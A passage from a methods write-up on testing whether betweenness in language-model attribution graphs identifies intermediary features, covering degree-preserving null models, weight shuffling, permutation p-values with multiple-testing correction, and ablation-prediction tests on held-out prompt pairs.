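To keep every edge running forwards, the program should swap a→b and c→d only if a and c share a layer and b and d share a layer. It should also reject any swap that would send influence to an earlier token. These swaps preserve each node's degrees and the number of edges between each pair of layers, and therefore the number of edges that skip over the middle of the model. *A Path Already Walked* recommends keeping the density between pairs of layers for the same reason.

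The null model also needs a rule for assigning weights to the rewired edges. If each weight stays with the node that receives it, every feature's inputs still add up to the same total, and its activation still makes sense. But this moves strong edges to new sources, so a high Z-score could come from either the wiring or the placement of the weights. For networks based on brain wiring, *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) recommends placing weights randomly on the real wiring, under the same rule as in the null model, and averaging over at least 25 draws. In an attribution graph, one can shuffle the weights among each feature's incoming edges without changing the wiring. If a feature loses its high score, the score depended on which of those edges were strong.

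Stricter null models are possible. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares an insect's brain with 1,000 random networks that keep degrees and weights, and then with others that also keep the pattern of connections between 18 cell classes. In an attribution graph, groups of features with similar meanings could serve as the classes. But a null model that keeps the connections between Texas features and "say Austin" features would also keep much of the path the researcher hopes to find, so a real intermediary could look ordinary.

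With 999 rewired graphs, one can calculate a p-value as in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026):

p = (1 + number of rewired graphs that score at least as high) / 1000.

The smallest possible p-value is 0.001. That is too large when testing 500 features at once, because a strict correction for 500 tests at the 5% level requires a p-value of 0.0001. A better method is to take the highest score in each rewired graph and count how often it matches or exceeds the highest score in the real one. This accounts for the fact that the researcher searched the whole graph for the highest score.

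A low p-value means that the feature's score is higher than expected given its layer and number of connections, not that the feature is an intermediary. A real intermediary could have a high p-value if it has so many connections that it also scores highly in the rewired graphs.

### Predicting ablations on new prompts

The last test uses the 20 pairs of prompts set aside at the start. Let E be the change in the "Austin" logit when "Dallas" replaces "Oakland" in the prompt, and let E(v) be the same change with feature v set to zero in both prompts. The difference E − E(v) estimates how much of the city's effect depends on v. A feature for "capital" might be essential to the answer but have E − E(v) near zero, because it does the same thing for both cities. For this reason, E − E(v) is a better target for the test than the plain effect of ablation.

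The next step is to test whether betweenness improves on simpler predictors: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, its total influence on the output, its number of connections and its layer. The hardest predictor to improve on is probably the amount of influence from Dallas to "Austin" that passes through the feature, T(s,v) · T(v,t) in the earlier notation. The test fits one model with all these predictors on the exploration prompts and another that adds betweenness, then compares their errors on the test prompts. The data have to be split by prompt, not by feature, because features from the same graph share the factors that made the country study misleading. Confidence intervals should likewise come from resampling whole prompts.

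Near-duplicates can compensate for one another, so the researcher should also ablate whole groups of them. Suitable controls are groups of the same size, from the same layers, with about the same total influence but low betweenness.

The researcher should also decide in advance what would count as failure, as in the country study. Betweenness would fail if its rankings changed with ordinary pruning settings, if rewired graphs often matched its top score, or if adding it didn't reduce the prediction error. With 500 features and 20 pairs of test prompts, ablating one feature at a time takes about 20,000 short model runs, which is a small job for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.
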